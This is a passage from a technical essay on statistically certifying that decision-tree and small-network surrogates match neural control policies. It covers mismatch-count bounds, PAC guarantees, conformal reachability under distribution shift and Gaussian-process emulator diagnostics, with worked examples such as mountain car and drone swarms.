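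The proofs and the simulations also both start with every drone placed uniformly at random. Farooq and Iqbal exclude clustered starts, starts near the boundary and deliberately adverse arrangements from their guarantee. They note that a user can put another starting distribution into the PRISM model and repeat the verification without fitting new trees. This would establish how the existing trees behave from those starts, but the 97.9% agreement was measured from the original random starts. Clustered drones would spend more time in crowded states, where most of the known disagreements lie, so the user would have to measure agreement again from the new starts before applying the result to the networks.

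## Guarantees from random samples

Unlike the competence envelope, a test of whether a surrogate matches its network needs no labelled examples from the new conditions. The correct answer is whatever the network does, and the tester can query the network in any state. By contrast, anyone testing a medical classifier at a new hospital has to wait until doctors have established the correct diagnoses. If an engineer plans to fit a weaker engine in mountain car, the tester can lower the engine power in the simulator, run the tree, query the network in the states the tree visits and count the mismatches.

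Random sampling can certify that the surrogate matches the neural policy on any distribution the tester can draw from, however far that distribution is from the data used to fit the surrogate. But the distribution the two policies will be run on may be unknown.

### Counting mismatches

Let $g$ be the fidelity gap under a distribution $D$. The chance that $n$ independent states from $D$ contain no mismatch is $(1-g)^n$. If a sample has none, the tester can reject every value of $g$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves

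$$g \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}$$

at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 states bounds the gap at 1%. The drone study would have needed a gap of 0.000035 to transfer its collision limit from the trees to the networks, and showing that takes about 86,000 states without a mismatch. The number of state variables and the size of the network do not enter the formula, whereas both can make a formal proof impossible.

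If the sample contains $d$ mismatches, the exact upper limit is the value of $g$ at which $d$ or fewer mismatches would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i} g^i (1-g)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

For small gaps, the upper bound on the gap is about $4.7/n$ with one mismatch and $10.5/n$ with five. The drones' trees differed from the networks on 2.1% of 20,000 held-out pairs, or about 420. If those pairs were independent, the upper bound on the gap under their distribution would be about 2.3%.

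A simpler rule is looser but lets the tester fix the sample size in advance. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses it to check a state machine extracted from a neural network. The user chooses a target agreement $p$, a tolerance $\gamma$ and an error probability $\varepsilon$, and the method draws

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

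inputs. It accepts the machine if at most a share $1-p$ of them are mismatches. By Hoeffding's inequality, a machine whose true agreement is below $p - \gamma$ passes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A tolerance of one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 14,979 inputs. The paper stresses that acceptance establishes fidelity under the sampling distribution and not exact equivalence. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates a decision tree's agreement in a similar way and weighs it against a second score, which favours small trees and more desirable features.

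These bounds apply to one surrogate, chosen before the tester draws the sample. VIPER produced 80 trees for Pong. If someone scored all 80 on the same states and reported the best, its score might be partly luck. Splitting the 5% error probability equally among the trees corrects for this, but raises the bound for a clean sample from $3/n$ to $\ln(80/0.05)/n$, or about $7.4/n$. Picking the tree first and then testing only that tree on fresh states keeps the bound at $3/n$.

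### Whole rollouts as the unit

Successive states in a rollout are not independent, and ignoring this can make a bound far too small. Suppose a tree copies its network perfectly in 95% of rollouts and disagrees at every step in the other 5%. Ten rollouts of 200 steps have a 60% chance of containing no disagreements. A tester who treated the 2,000 matching states as independent would then report a gap below 0.15%, when the true gap is 5%.

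Keeping a single random step from each rollout makes the states independent but wastes most of the data. It is usually better to treat the whole rollout as one observation. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) take this approach in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* when they calibrate predictions of a drone's flight. Their trajectories are independent draws, even though the points within each one may depend on each other.

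For the drones, a rollout counts as clean if no tree disagrees with its network at any step. About 430 consecutive clean rollouts would show, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a run with the trees ever differing from a run with the networks is at most 0.7%. Added to the trees' 0.3% collision risk, this would keep the networks' collision risk within the 1% limit. At 200 steps each, 430 rollouts contain 86,000 states, the same number as before. But 86,000 independent states would require 86,000 separate rollouts, so counting whole rollouts reaches the same conclusion with 1/200 of the simulation.

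A tester is unlikely to see 430 rollouts without a mismatch from those trees, because nearly every rollout would contain one if mismatches were independent. Other surrogates match their networks less closely. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports fidelity averaged over 100 episodes of two Atari games. A logistic regression fitted to a PPO network in Ms. Pac-Man agreed with it 82.9% of the time but played badly, while a decision tree in Road Runner played better than its network despite a fidelity of only 54.7%. Larger samples would only make these fidelity estimates more precise.

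When most rollouts contain mismatches, the tester can still bound the average mismatch rate. The tester measures the share of steps with a mismatch in each rollout, which is between 0 and 1, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the mean. With 1,000 rollouts and a mean of 2.1%, the true average rate is at most 6.0% at 95% confidence. With 10,000 rollouts and the same mean, it is at most 3.3%. The inequality allows for the worst case, in which every rollout is either perfect or entirely wrong, so a bound that used the observed spread between rollouts would usually be tighter.

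### Certifying a tree with its own fitting data

A held-out test requires extra queries, but a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, from computational learning theory, uses only the fitting data. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) applies this guarantee to decision trees that imitate BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that fill in a missing word.

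The sentences follow a template that gives a person's period of birth, region of birth and occupation. The model fills in the pronoun at the start, and the tree predicts whether it will be "she" or "he". Five periods, nine regions and eight occupations make 360 sentences, each represented as 22 yes/no features for the tree.

The argument takes the candidate trees all at once. A tree that disagrees with the model on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of sentences matches it on $m$ random ones with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If there are $|\mathcal H|$ candidate trees, the chance that any such tree gets through without a mismatch is at most

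$$|\mathcal H|\,(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Once $m$ is large enough to push this below $\delta$, every tree that fits the sample perfectly has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It does not matter how the algorithm found the tree. Since a small tree seldom fits perfectly, Ozaki and colleagues extend the result to trees with up to $k$ mismatches in the sample:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal H|\,(k+1)\,\varepsilon^{1-k}}{\delta}\right) + k\right] + k.$$

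With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, trees with three internal nodes need 124 sentences if they must fit perfectly and 349 if they may miss 15. Trees with 18 nodes need 321 and 546, respectively. In the experiments, trees needed about 18 nodes to fit every sampled sentence and 10 to miss at most five. The models took between 85 and 510 seconds to label a sample.

The sample has to be large mainly because the tree is chosen from so many candidates. Ozaki and colleagues count $3^{22}$ candidates with three nodes, or about 31 billion. Testing a tree fixed in advance would take only 11 fresh sentences without a mismatch for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The PAC route is therefore useful mainly when queries are so limited that none can be set aside for a separate test. In this case study, the largest samples exceed the 360 sentences that exist, so labelling each sentence once instead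 would have given the exact fidelity.

The theorem holds for any distribution, but its conclusion applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. If that distribution gives all 360 sentences equal weight, the certificate doesn't extend to a ninth occupation or a differently worded sentence. Even within the template, the certificate is weak because each occupation appears in only 45 sentences, or 12.5% of them, so a tree could be wrong on every nurse sentence and still have a gap below 20%. This matters because the trees are meant to show which occupations the models associate with which pronoun. The most common rule in the extracted trees was that nurses are female, and agreement on the sampled nurse sentences supports that rule far better than the overall bound does.

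Ozaki and colleagues also assume that some candidate tree reproduces the model exactly, but a small tree can rarely do this for a network. The counting argument does not need this assumption. Without it, the only risk is that no tree passes.

### Bounding the size of a discrepancy

For continuous actions, the tester wants to know how much the two policies can differ and how far their runs can diverge as a result. To bound these differences, conformal prediction ranks the ones measured in a calibration sample and uses one of the largest as a bound on the next difference.

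*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses it to verify controllers that take images as input. In the paper's version of mountain car, the controller receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and the car's velocity, and outputs a continuous force. No verification tool can handle thousands of pixels, so the paper approximates the controller with small networks that take the position and velocity directly. These surrogates have two layers of 20 neurons, which makes them small enough for a solver but not readable.

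1. Divide the starting states into regions and train small networks to imitate the image-based controller on runs from them.
2. Use a verification tool to compute a set that contains every state the small network can reach from a given group of starting states.
3. Draw 60 random starts in each region, run both controllers from each, and record the largest distance between the two runs at any step.
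4. Take a high-ranking value from these 60 distances and widen the computed set by that amount in every direction.
5. Declare the starting states safe if the widened set lies inside the goal at the final step.

The ranking rule works as follows. With $k$ calibration runs and an error probability $\alpha$, the bound is the $r$-th smallest distance, where

$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For 60 runs and 5% error, $61 \times 0.95 = 57.95$, so $r$ is 58 and the bound is the third largest distance. The distance for one more start, drawn in the same way, is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the 58th smallest of the others with probability at least 58/61, or 95.1%. This argument does not depend on the type of controller or on how the distances are distributed. It would work equally well for a decision tree, provided the verification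 tool could handle the tree's abrupt changes of action.

Each run contributes only its largest distance, so a single bound covers all the steps at once. Calibrating every step and variable separately would require splitting the error probability among them. Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000 calibration runs for a drone with 12 state variables and 100 steps. They calculate that an earlier method that calibrates separately would need at least 24 million to reach 99.99% confidence.

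Geng and colleagues also tried bounding the difference between the two controllers' actions and widening the small network's output by that bound at every step. They compared both versions with a baseline that applies conformal prediction to the image-based controller without any surrogate. As a reference, they divided the starting states into small cells and called a cell safe if ten random runs from it all ended in the goal. The table gives the share of safe cells that each method verified, using several small networks per task.

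| Task | No surrogate | Bound on distance between runs | Bound on difference in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

In every case, at least 97.9% of the cells that a method declared safe were actually safe. The surrogate method that bounds the distance between runs verified more cells than the baseline in all three tasks. The version that bounds the difference between actions did worse because the verification tool must allow for the largest difference recurring at every step in the most harmful direction, which enlarges the set of possible states.

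They then added random noise to the true state before generating each image. At the larger of the two noise levels in their table, the distance-based version verified 52.7% of safe cells for the pendulum, 41.9% for mountain car and 62.5% for cart-pole. The action-based version dropped to 19.2%, 6.6% and 60.4%. The method verified far fewer cells with noise, but its remaining verdicts were still right at least 97.5% of the time.

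### A random start, not every start

The 95% in the conformal bound applies to one new start drawn at random from the same region. Geng and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that with probability at least 95% the widened set contains everything the image-based controller can reach from the whole region. Their proof, however, bounds the distance only for a randomly drawn start.

Suppose that a shadow falls across the image in 1% of a region, and that the controller behaves quite differently from its surrogate there. The bound is the third largest of 60 distances, so up to two extreme values do not affect it. With a probability of about 98%, at most two of the 60 starts land in the shadow, and the widened set then leaves out the runs that begin there. The conformal guarantee remains true, since 99% of random starts are covered, but the verdict "safe" is not guaranteed for starts in the shadow.

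Geng and colleagues also extend the guarantee to all regions jointly, which raises a similar problem. Mountain car has 72 regions, each with its own calibration sample. If each bound independently had a 5% chance of failing, all 72 would hold only 2.5% of the time. The 95% does apply to a start drawn at random from all the regions together. The reference answers have the same limitation on a smaller scale. A cell where one start in ten fails would pass ten random runs 35% of the time.

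The 95% guarantee is an average over random calibration samples, so the bound from a particular sample may cover less. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, point out that with 100 calibration runs and a 5% error probability, there is a 43.6% chance that the bound covers less than 95% of new runs. For the 60 runs in *Bridging Dimensions*, the chance is about 42%. Someone who issues a single certificate needs confidence in that particular bound, and can get it by using a higher-ranked calibration distance as the bound. The largest of 60 distances covers at least 95% of new runs with more than 95% confidence, and at least 59 runs are needed to reach that confidence. Bounding the chance of a mismatch at 5% with the same confidence also takes 59 rollouts without a mismatch, because both calculations use the probability that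 every draw misses the worst 5%.

The stricter rule makes the sets larger, but the increase shrinks with more calibration runs. In a five-variable linear system, Huang and colleagues found that the rule enlarged the final set's volume by 39% with 59 runs, 27% with 100 and 3% with 5,000.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, bring the randomness of the start into the formula. They learn a model of an unknown environment, use 1,000 runs to calibrate how far its predictions can be off, and check 2,000 further random starts against the widened predictions. If a share $\hat x$ of $N$ starts passes, their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

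$$\left(\hat x - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

With Ma and colleagues' settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound cannot exceed 82.9% even if all 2,000 starts pass. By comparison, 1,000 real runs without a violation would show directly that at least 99.7% of runs are safe, for that policy and that horizon. Using a model is worthwhile if someone wants to train the policy against the predicted sets, as they do.

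The theorem also assumes that the prediction error stays within its bound with probability $1-\alpha$ for every fixed start, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over random starts. The average guarantee justifies subtracting $\alpha$ from the share of verified starts, but not multiplying that share by $1-\alpha$. The difference is small when nearly all starts are verified. If only 20% are verified and $\alpha = 0.1$, multiplying gives 18% and subtracting gives 10%.

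### When the distribution changes

A tester who can simulate the new conditions should draw a new sample. Ma and colleagues collect new runs whenever the policy changes during training, because the changed policy visits different states. The other methods reuse a sample from the old conditions, and each requires some knowledge of the new conditions.

Reweighting needs the most detailed knowledge. If $D'$ is the new distribution, the gap under it equals an average over the old one,

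$$1 - F_{D'} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\!\left[\frac{D'(s)}{D(s)}\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi(s)\ne\pi(s)\}\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a mismatch and 0 otherwise. Conformal prediction has a weighted version as well, which, as Huang and colleagues note, requires known likelihood ratios. The tester must know how much more or less common each state has become, and every state that can occur under $D'$ must have been possible under $D$. Suppose mountain car's starting positions narrow to the rightmost quarter of their usual range. Rollouts that began there get a weight of four and the rest get zero, so 1,000 old rollouts are worth about 250. Reweighting is therefore useful mainly to someone who has a fixed log and cannot run the system again.

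Hashemi and colleagues require much less, only an upper bound $\tau$ on the total shift. In their experiments, they measure the shift by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event. A bound that held for a share $1-\varepsilon$ of runs in the simulator then holds for at least $1-\varepsilon-\tau$ after the shift. To keep the original guarantee, the tester picks a higher rank in the calibration sample, which widens the bound. This is impossible if $\tau$ is at least as large as the permitted error $\varepsilon$, so no sample is large enough to keep a 95% guarantee under a shift of 0.05.

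Tests on a 12-variable drone and an unstable oscillator used stronger random disturbances after calibration than during it. In both cases, the surrogate was a neural network that predicts the whole run from its starting state.

| System and increase in noise variance | Guaranteed coverage | Coverage if calibration ignores the shift | Coverage with the wider bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 1.8 times | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
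| Drone, 2.2 times | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator, 1.9 times | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

The wider bound achieved its guaranteed coverage every time, but the ordinary one did not. However, Hashemi and colleagues had to check that the shift was within the limit, so they compared 300,000 runs from the simulator and the altered system. With that many runs from the new conditions, one could measure the coverage there directly.

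The same addition applies to fidelity. A gap of 2.1% can grow to at most 12.1% under a shift of 0.1.

Only the distribution of the discrepancies has to stay within $\tau$, though, and it shifts by no more than the distribution of the runs. A slightly weaker engine may change almost every state in mountain car, giving a total variation close to 1, yet leave the mismatch rate unchanged. The tester cannot establish that the rate is unchanged from the old sample, and needs either a test under the new conditions or an argument about the two policies.

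Huang and colleagues give a guarantee that does not require limiting the distribution shift. They fit a linear model to a system with unknown equations and calibrate a bound on the error of its predictions, given the actual starting state and inputs. Part of this error comes from random disturbances, which do not depend on the controller. The rest comes from flaws in the model, and only this part depends on the starting state and the controller. If model flaws never contribute more than $b$ to the calibrated score, widening the bound by $2b$ makes it valid for every controller and every distribution of starting states. The starting states and inputs must stay within sets declared in advance, and the disturbances must keep their distribution.

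In the experiments, the sets contained at least 99.98% of runs on average without this widening, even when the runs began at the corners of the declared set and a different controller chose the inputs. Two methods that calibrated the states directly produced sets about a sixth as large, but under the worst combination of starting point and input, their coverage fell from about 98% to 66.7% for one and 11.3% for the other. The true system was linear and the horizon was only five steps, so the model's errors were small. Huang and colleagues leave estimating $b$ from data to future work.

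For a surrogate of a neural policy, meeting this last requirement would already solve the certification problem. A tree and a deterministic network each give a fixed action in any given state, so no part of their discrepancy is random disturbance that stays the same when the states change, and $b$ has to cover all of it. The tester would need to know the largest discrepancy anywhere in the declared set, which is what a solver tries to establish, and knowing it would make the calibration sample unnecessary.

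## Checking a surrogate as statisticians check an emulator

Random samples show how often two policies disagree, but they give no estimate for a particular untested state. To make one, a tester has to assume that the discrepancy there resembles the discrepancy in nearby tested states. Statisticians have made this kind of assumption since the 1980s, when they began replacing slow simulators with emulators, and they have developed checks that can show when it is wrong.

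Statisticians turned to emulators to save computing time. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, notes that a full study of how a simulator responds to its inputs may take millions of runs, and that even one million runs of one second each take 11.5 days. Sacks and colleagues helped found the statistical approach in 1989. They ran the simulator at a few chosen inputs and treated its output everywhere else as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan treated the discrepancy between a simulator and the real system in the same way, as a second unknown function.

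O'Hagan sets two conditions for an emulator. At an input where someone has run the simulator, it should return the known output with no uncertainty. Everywhere else, it should give a plausible prediction with a realistic range around it. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through every known output but fails the second condition. A decision tree of limited size usually fails both, because it mispredicts some of the data it was fitted to and gives no range for its actions.

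### From a few runs to a prediction everywhere

The usual emulator is a Gaussian process, which extends the normal distribution from single numbers to whole functions. Before seeing any runs, the statistician chooses an expected output $m(x)$ for every input $x$, a variance $\sigma^2$ around it, and a rule for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is

$$C(x,x') = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{x-x'}{\psi}\right)^2\right].$$

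The correlation length $\psi$ sets how far apart two inputs can be before the output at one is of little use for predicting the output at the other.

Suppose the simulator has returned outputs $\mathbf y$ at $n$ inputs, where the expected outputs were $\mathbf m$. Let the matrix $A$ hold the correlations among those inputs, and let the vector $\mathbf t(x)$ hold their correlations with a new input $x$. The rules for normal distributions then give an updated mean and variance:

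$$m^*(x) = m(x) + \mathbf t(x)^\top A^{-1}(\mathbf y - \mathbf m), \qquad v^*(x) = \sigma^2\left[1 - \mathbf t(x)^\top A^{-1}\mathbf t(x)\right].$$

For example, take $m(x)=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $\psi=1$, with an output of 1 at $x=0$ and an output of 2 at $x=1$.

| Input $x$ | Predicted output | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
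| 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The uncertainty is zero at the two runs, small between them and large beyond them. By $x=3$ the prediction has almost returned to the values chosen at the start, so the two runs give almost no information about the output there.

The formula for the variance does not contain the outputs $\mathbf y$, so the variance depends on where the runs were made and only indirectly on what they returned, as Graziani and Ngom (2025) point out in *Kernel Model Validation*. If the second output had been 200 instead of 2, the last column of the table would be the same. In practice, statisticians estimate $\sigma^2$ and $\psi$ from the runs, so surprising outputs affect the uncertainty, but only through these few numbers, which apply to the whole input space. Changing $\psi$ to 2, for example, reduces the standard deviation at $x=2$ from 0.92 to 0.50 for the same two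 runs.

Assuming that the function is smooth lets the statistician use far fewer runs. O'Hagan estimates the average output of the function $x + 3\sin(x/2)$ when $x$ varies randomly around 3.5. An emulator built from three runs estimates this average with a standard deviation of 0.051. Random sampling would need about 500 runs to be as precise.

### Testing an emulator on new runs

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, developed what became the standard checks. They run the simulator at $k$ new inputs $x_i$, obtain outputs $y_i$, and divide each prediction error by the emulator's own standard deviation:

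$$e_i = \frac{y_i - m^*(x_i)}{\sqrt{v^*(x_i)}}.$$

If the emulator is sound, these standardised errors roughly follow a standard normal distribution. A value beyond 2 in either direction is therefore suspect, but about one in twenty will be that large by chance. The mogp-emulator *Procedure*, a guide that accompanies emulation software, therefore advises looking for values beyond 3 or for clusters of large errors.

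Individual errors can look harmless when their combination is nearly impossible. Suppose two new inputs lie so close together that the emulator's errors at them should have a correlation of 0.95. If one error is $+1$ and the other $-1$, neither is suspect, yet two such close neighbours should not err in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. With $V$ for the covariance matrix of the emulator's predictions at the new inputs, and $\mathbf y^*$ and $\mathbf m^*$ for the outputs and predictions there,

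$$D = (\mathbf y^* - \mathbf m^*)^\top V^{-1} (\mathbf y^* - \mathbf m^*).$$

A sound emulator gives a value near $k$. For the two neighbours, $D$ is 40 instead of 2.

To find the source of a high total, Bastos and O'Hagan split it into uncorrelated errors with a method called pivoted Cholesky decomposition. The method starts with the new input where the emulator's predictive variance is largest, then repeatedly picks the input with the largest variance given the outputs already included. Each error then measures only the deviation that the earlier outputs don't predict. In the example, the first error is 1. Given that error, the expected value at the neighbour is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the observed $-1$ becomes an error of $-6.2$. The squares of 1 and $-6.2$ add up to the distance of 40, apart from rounding.

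Different faults in the emulator tend to produce different patterns of error:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One isolated large error | Unusual behaviour near that input |
| Large errors with the same sign in one part of the space | Wrong choice of $m(x)$, or smoothness that varies |
| Large errors close to the original runs | Correlation length too long |
| Large errors with no clear pattern | $\sigma^2$ too small |
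| Large uncorrelated errors early in the pivoted order | $\sigma^2$ too small, or variability that differs across the space |
| Large uncorrelated errors late in the pivoted order | Correlation length too long, or wrong form of correlation |

Unusually small errors point to the opposite faults, such as a variance that is too large. Errors that are too large and too small can cancel out in the total, so Bastos and O'Hagan also count how many new outputs fall inside their 95% intervals.

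Bastos and O'Hagan's first example is an artificial function of two inputs, with 20 runs to build the emulator and 25 to test it. Checks that ignored correlation showed no problem. The squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs lay inside their intervals. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4. The two largest uncorrelated errors came late in the order, both at low values of the first input, where the function changes quickly. Bastos and O'Hagan rebuilt the emulator with the test runs and five more. The estimated correlation length for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and on 30 new runs the distance was 51.1, still high but much less so.

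The second example is a real simulator with five inputs, the Nilson–Kuusk model of how a plant canopy reflects light. An emulator built from 150 runs had a distance of 750 on 100 new runs, and only 80% of outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. Plots of the errors showed that the simulator behaved differently once the fifth input passed about 700. Bastos and O'Hagan moved half of the test runs into the fitting data, let $m(x)$ follow a curve in the fifth input and modelled the logarithm of the output. On the other 50 runs, the distance was 63.9 and 94% of outputs fell inside their intervals. Those 50 runs had already helped reveal the fault and suggest the repair, so they were a weaker test than new runs. Bastos and O'Hagan would have preferred new runs but had no access to the simulator.

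They also say that the validation inputs must cover all of the space in which anyone intends to use the emulator, a rule that applies directly to surrogates. Otherwise, an emulator can pass every check and still be wrong where it was never checked. The spacing of the inputs also matters. Graziani and Ngom note that widely spaced test points can confirm how a function behaves over long distances but not over short ones.

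### A discrepancy model for mountain car

Since a decision tree gives no estimate of its uncertainty, none of these checks can apply to it directly. A tester could instead fit a Gaussian process to the discrepancy between the tree and the network, then validate the Gaussian process. O'Hagan recommends a similar approach for ordinary emulators, in which a simple regression captures the main trend and the Gaussian process models what is left over. Here the tree would replace the regression.

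No published work appears to do this for a neural policy, so the procedure is a proposal by analogy. The closest precedent is *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (Li, Grant and Griffiths, 2022), which fits Gaussian processes to the outputs of families of networks, such as 50 networks with the same design and different random weights, to learn how such networks tend to behave. It does not model one trained policy or its discrepancy from a readable copy.

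In the version of mountain car where the action is a force between −1 and 1, the steps would be:

1. Declare the domain of use, for instance every combination of position and velocity that the car can reach.
2. Spread 100 states over this domain, query both policies in each and record the discrepancy $d(s) = \hat\pi(s) - \pi(s)$.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to $d$, with an expected value of zero and separate correlation lengths for position and velocity.
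4. Query both policies in 50 new states that also cover the domain, and compute the standardised errors, the Mahalanobis distance and the uncorrelated errors.
5. If the checks fail, use the pattern of errors to revise the model, add the 50 states to its fitting data and test it on another new set.
6. If the checks pass, report the predicted discrepancy and its range across the domain.

Suppose a tester measures the discrepancy only for cars at rest at the two ends of the usual starting range, and finds 0.1 at position −0.6 and 0.2 at position −0.4. With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\psi=0.2$, the earlier table applies again, with each unit of $x$ standing for 0.2 in position and each unit of output for 0.1 in force. The model predicts a discrepancy of 0.17 at position −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and almost no discrepancy at position 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tree pushes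 with a force of 0.45 at position 0 while the network applies none, the standardised error there is about 4.5 and the model fails. The tester would miss this failure if every validation state were between −0.6 and −0.4.

A validated model would still not bound the largest discrepancy directly, because about one state in twenty lies outside its 95% interval even if the model is right. O'Hagan draws whole random functions from an emulator to see how much a quantity of interest could vary, and the same technique would work here. The tester would draw 1,000 possible discrepancy surfaces and record the largest value on each. If 950 of these maxima were below 0.3, the tester could certify with 95% confidence that the two forces never differ by more than 0.3 in the domain. The tester would have to list the Gaussian process among the certificate's assumptions.

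Discrete actions need a different target. If $d$ is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the states used to fit the model may include no mismatches. The three-leaf tree discussed earlier disagrees with its two-neuron network on 0.02% of the rectangle, so 100 random states have a 98% chance of containing no mismatch. Every recorded value and the estimate of $\sigma^2$ would then be zero, and the model would predict perfect agreement with no uncertainty.

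The network's score is more informative than its action, because it shows how close the network is to switching. In that example the network pushes right when its score is positive. A tester could build an emulator of the score and convert each prediction into a probability,

$$\Pr[\text{network pushes right in } s] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m^*(s)}{\sqrt{v^*(s)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a predicted score of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, there is a 31% chance that the network pushes right. If the tree pushes left there, that is also the chance of a mismatch. In the triangle where the two policies disagree, the network's score lies between 0 and 0.1, while over the whole rectangle it ranges from −0.1 to 7.2. An accurate emulator would therefore mark the triangle as a region to query more closely, even if none of the first 100 states fell inside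 it.

### Cheap queries and exact answers

A neural policy is easier to emulate than a physical simulator in two respects. A small network returns its action almost instantly, so the tester can always obtain new validation data, which Bastos and O'Hagan could not do for the canopy model. A deterministic policy also returns the same action every time for the same input, so the checks apply in their original form.

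An emulator is also less useful when the policies are quick to query. In mountain car, a computer can compare the two policies on a grid of a million states, so a discrepancy model adds little. It becomes useful when there are too many variables for a grid. With the drones' 14 observations, ten values of each would make 100 trillion states. But an ordinary Gaussian process cannot be fitted to millions of queries. According to *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025), the computation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

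O'Hagan addresses the problem of many inputs by noting that simulators seldom respond strongly to all of them. Two hundred runs are sparse in 25 dimensions but can be dense enough if only five inputs matter, and the estimated correlation lengths show which ones do. This reduction may help less when emulating the discrepancy between a surrogate and a policy. In the power grid study, the tree and the network relied mainly on different inputs, so the difference between them could depend on both sets. O'Hagan also warns that the reduction works only in the right coordinates. If the output depends on the sum of 15 inputs, all 15 look equally important. Neural policies may have this problem because each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

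### Jumps, creases and images

A Gaussian process with the usual correlation rule assumes that the output changes smoothly, but actions jump at decision boundaries. O'Hagan acknowledges that an emulator will smooth over a jump and represent the simulator poorly around it. Flowers and colleagues fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to 100 runs of a sine wave that rises by 10 when $x$ passes 50 and drops back at 70. The fit blurred both jumps, treated the sine wave as noise and gave a wide range everywhere, even far from either jump. The correlation rule depends only on distance, so for a prediction at 45, runs at 35 and 55 count equally, although the second is on the other side of the jump.

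Their remedy is to sort the outputs into a low and a high group, train a classifier to predict the group from the input, and give the predicted probability to the Gaussian process as an extra input. They then fit the Gaussian process only to nearby runs. The resulting emulator followed both the jumps and the wave, with extra uncertainty only around the jumps. A policy tester would have less work, because the network's chosen action already supplies the group. The tree's jumps are even easier to handle, because its thresholds are known exactly. For continuous actions, the tester could keep the tree's jumps out of the emulator by emulating the network alone and subtracting the tree's output afterwards. But the emulator would have to reproduce the whole network without using the tree's output.

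Methods that divide the input space become less accurate as the number of variables grows. *Mind the Jumps* (Adjetey and She, 2025) reports that tree-based partitions work well with up to about five variables but lose accuracy near boundaries when there are more than ten. Methods that use only neighbouring runs fail close to a boundary because the neighbours come from both sides. Adjetey and She's method detects and discounts the neighbours that do not fit, and they report good predictions with hundreds of variables.

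A network's smoothness varies across its input space, even away from jumps. The slope of a ReLU network can change greatly at each crease where a neuron switches on or off. Using one correlation length for the whole space therefore makes the ranges too wide where the output is nearly flat and too narrow where it is steep. When Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to ReLU networks, it captured the general rise and fall of their outputs but not the sharp crease.

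Other types of model may fit better than Gaussian processes but provide less information about their own errors. *Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (Angione, Silverman and Yaneske, 2020) compared nine methods on a simulation of social care in the United Kingdom. Neural networks and boosted trees were more accurate than Gaussian processes in most scenarios. The paper also notes that the originators of the Gaussian process approach reserve the word "emulator" for methods that provide a full probability distribution. Without such a distribution, a discrepancy model would, like the tree, give the tester a prediction but no range.

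Images are harder still, because each mountain car picture in *Bridging Dimensions* would count as 4,096 inputs, one per pixel. The usual correlation rule compares two pictures pixel by pixel, which may not reflect whether they show similar situations. Moving the car slightly changes some pixels completely, while a small change in brightness alters them all. The tester could use the car's position and velocity as inputs instead, but the certificate would then cover only pictures generated from those two numbers in the usual way.

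### Uncertainty where there are no data

A tester who looks only at the predictions can miss a wrong correlation rule. Graziani and Ngom generated a rough curve and fitted it with a rule meant for very smooth functions. The predictions stayed fairly close to 80 held-out points, so the model might have passed a check of average error. But the Mahalanobis distance was 129, when about 80 was expected, and a value that large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. A rule for moderately smooth functions gave 85.8, and the rule that had generated the curve gave 80.7. Validation can therefore expose a poor rule where there are test points, but two different rules can both pass, as they did here, and may give different ranges farther from those points.

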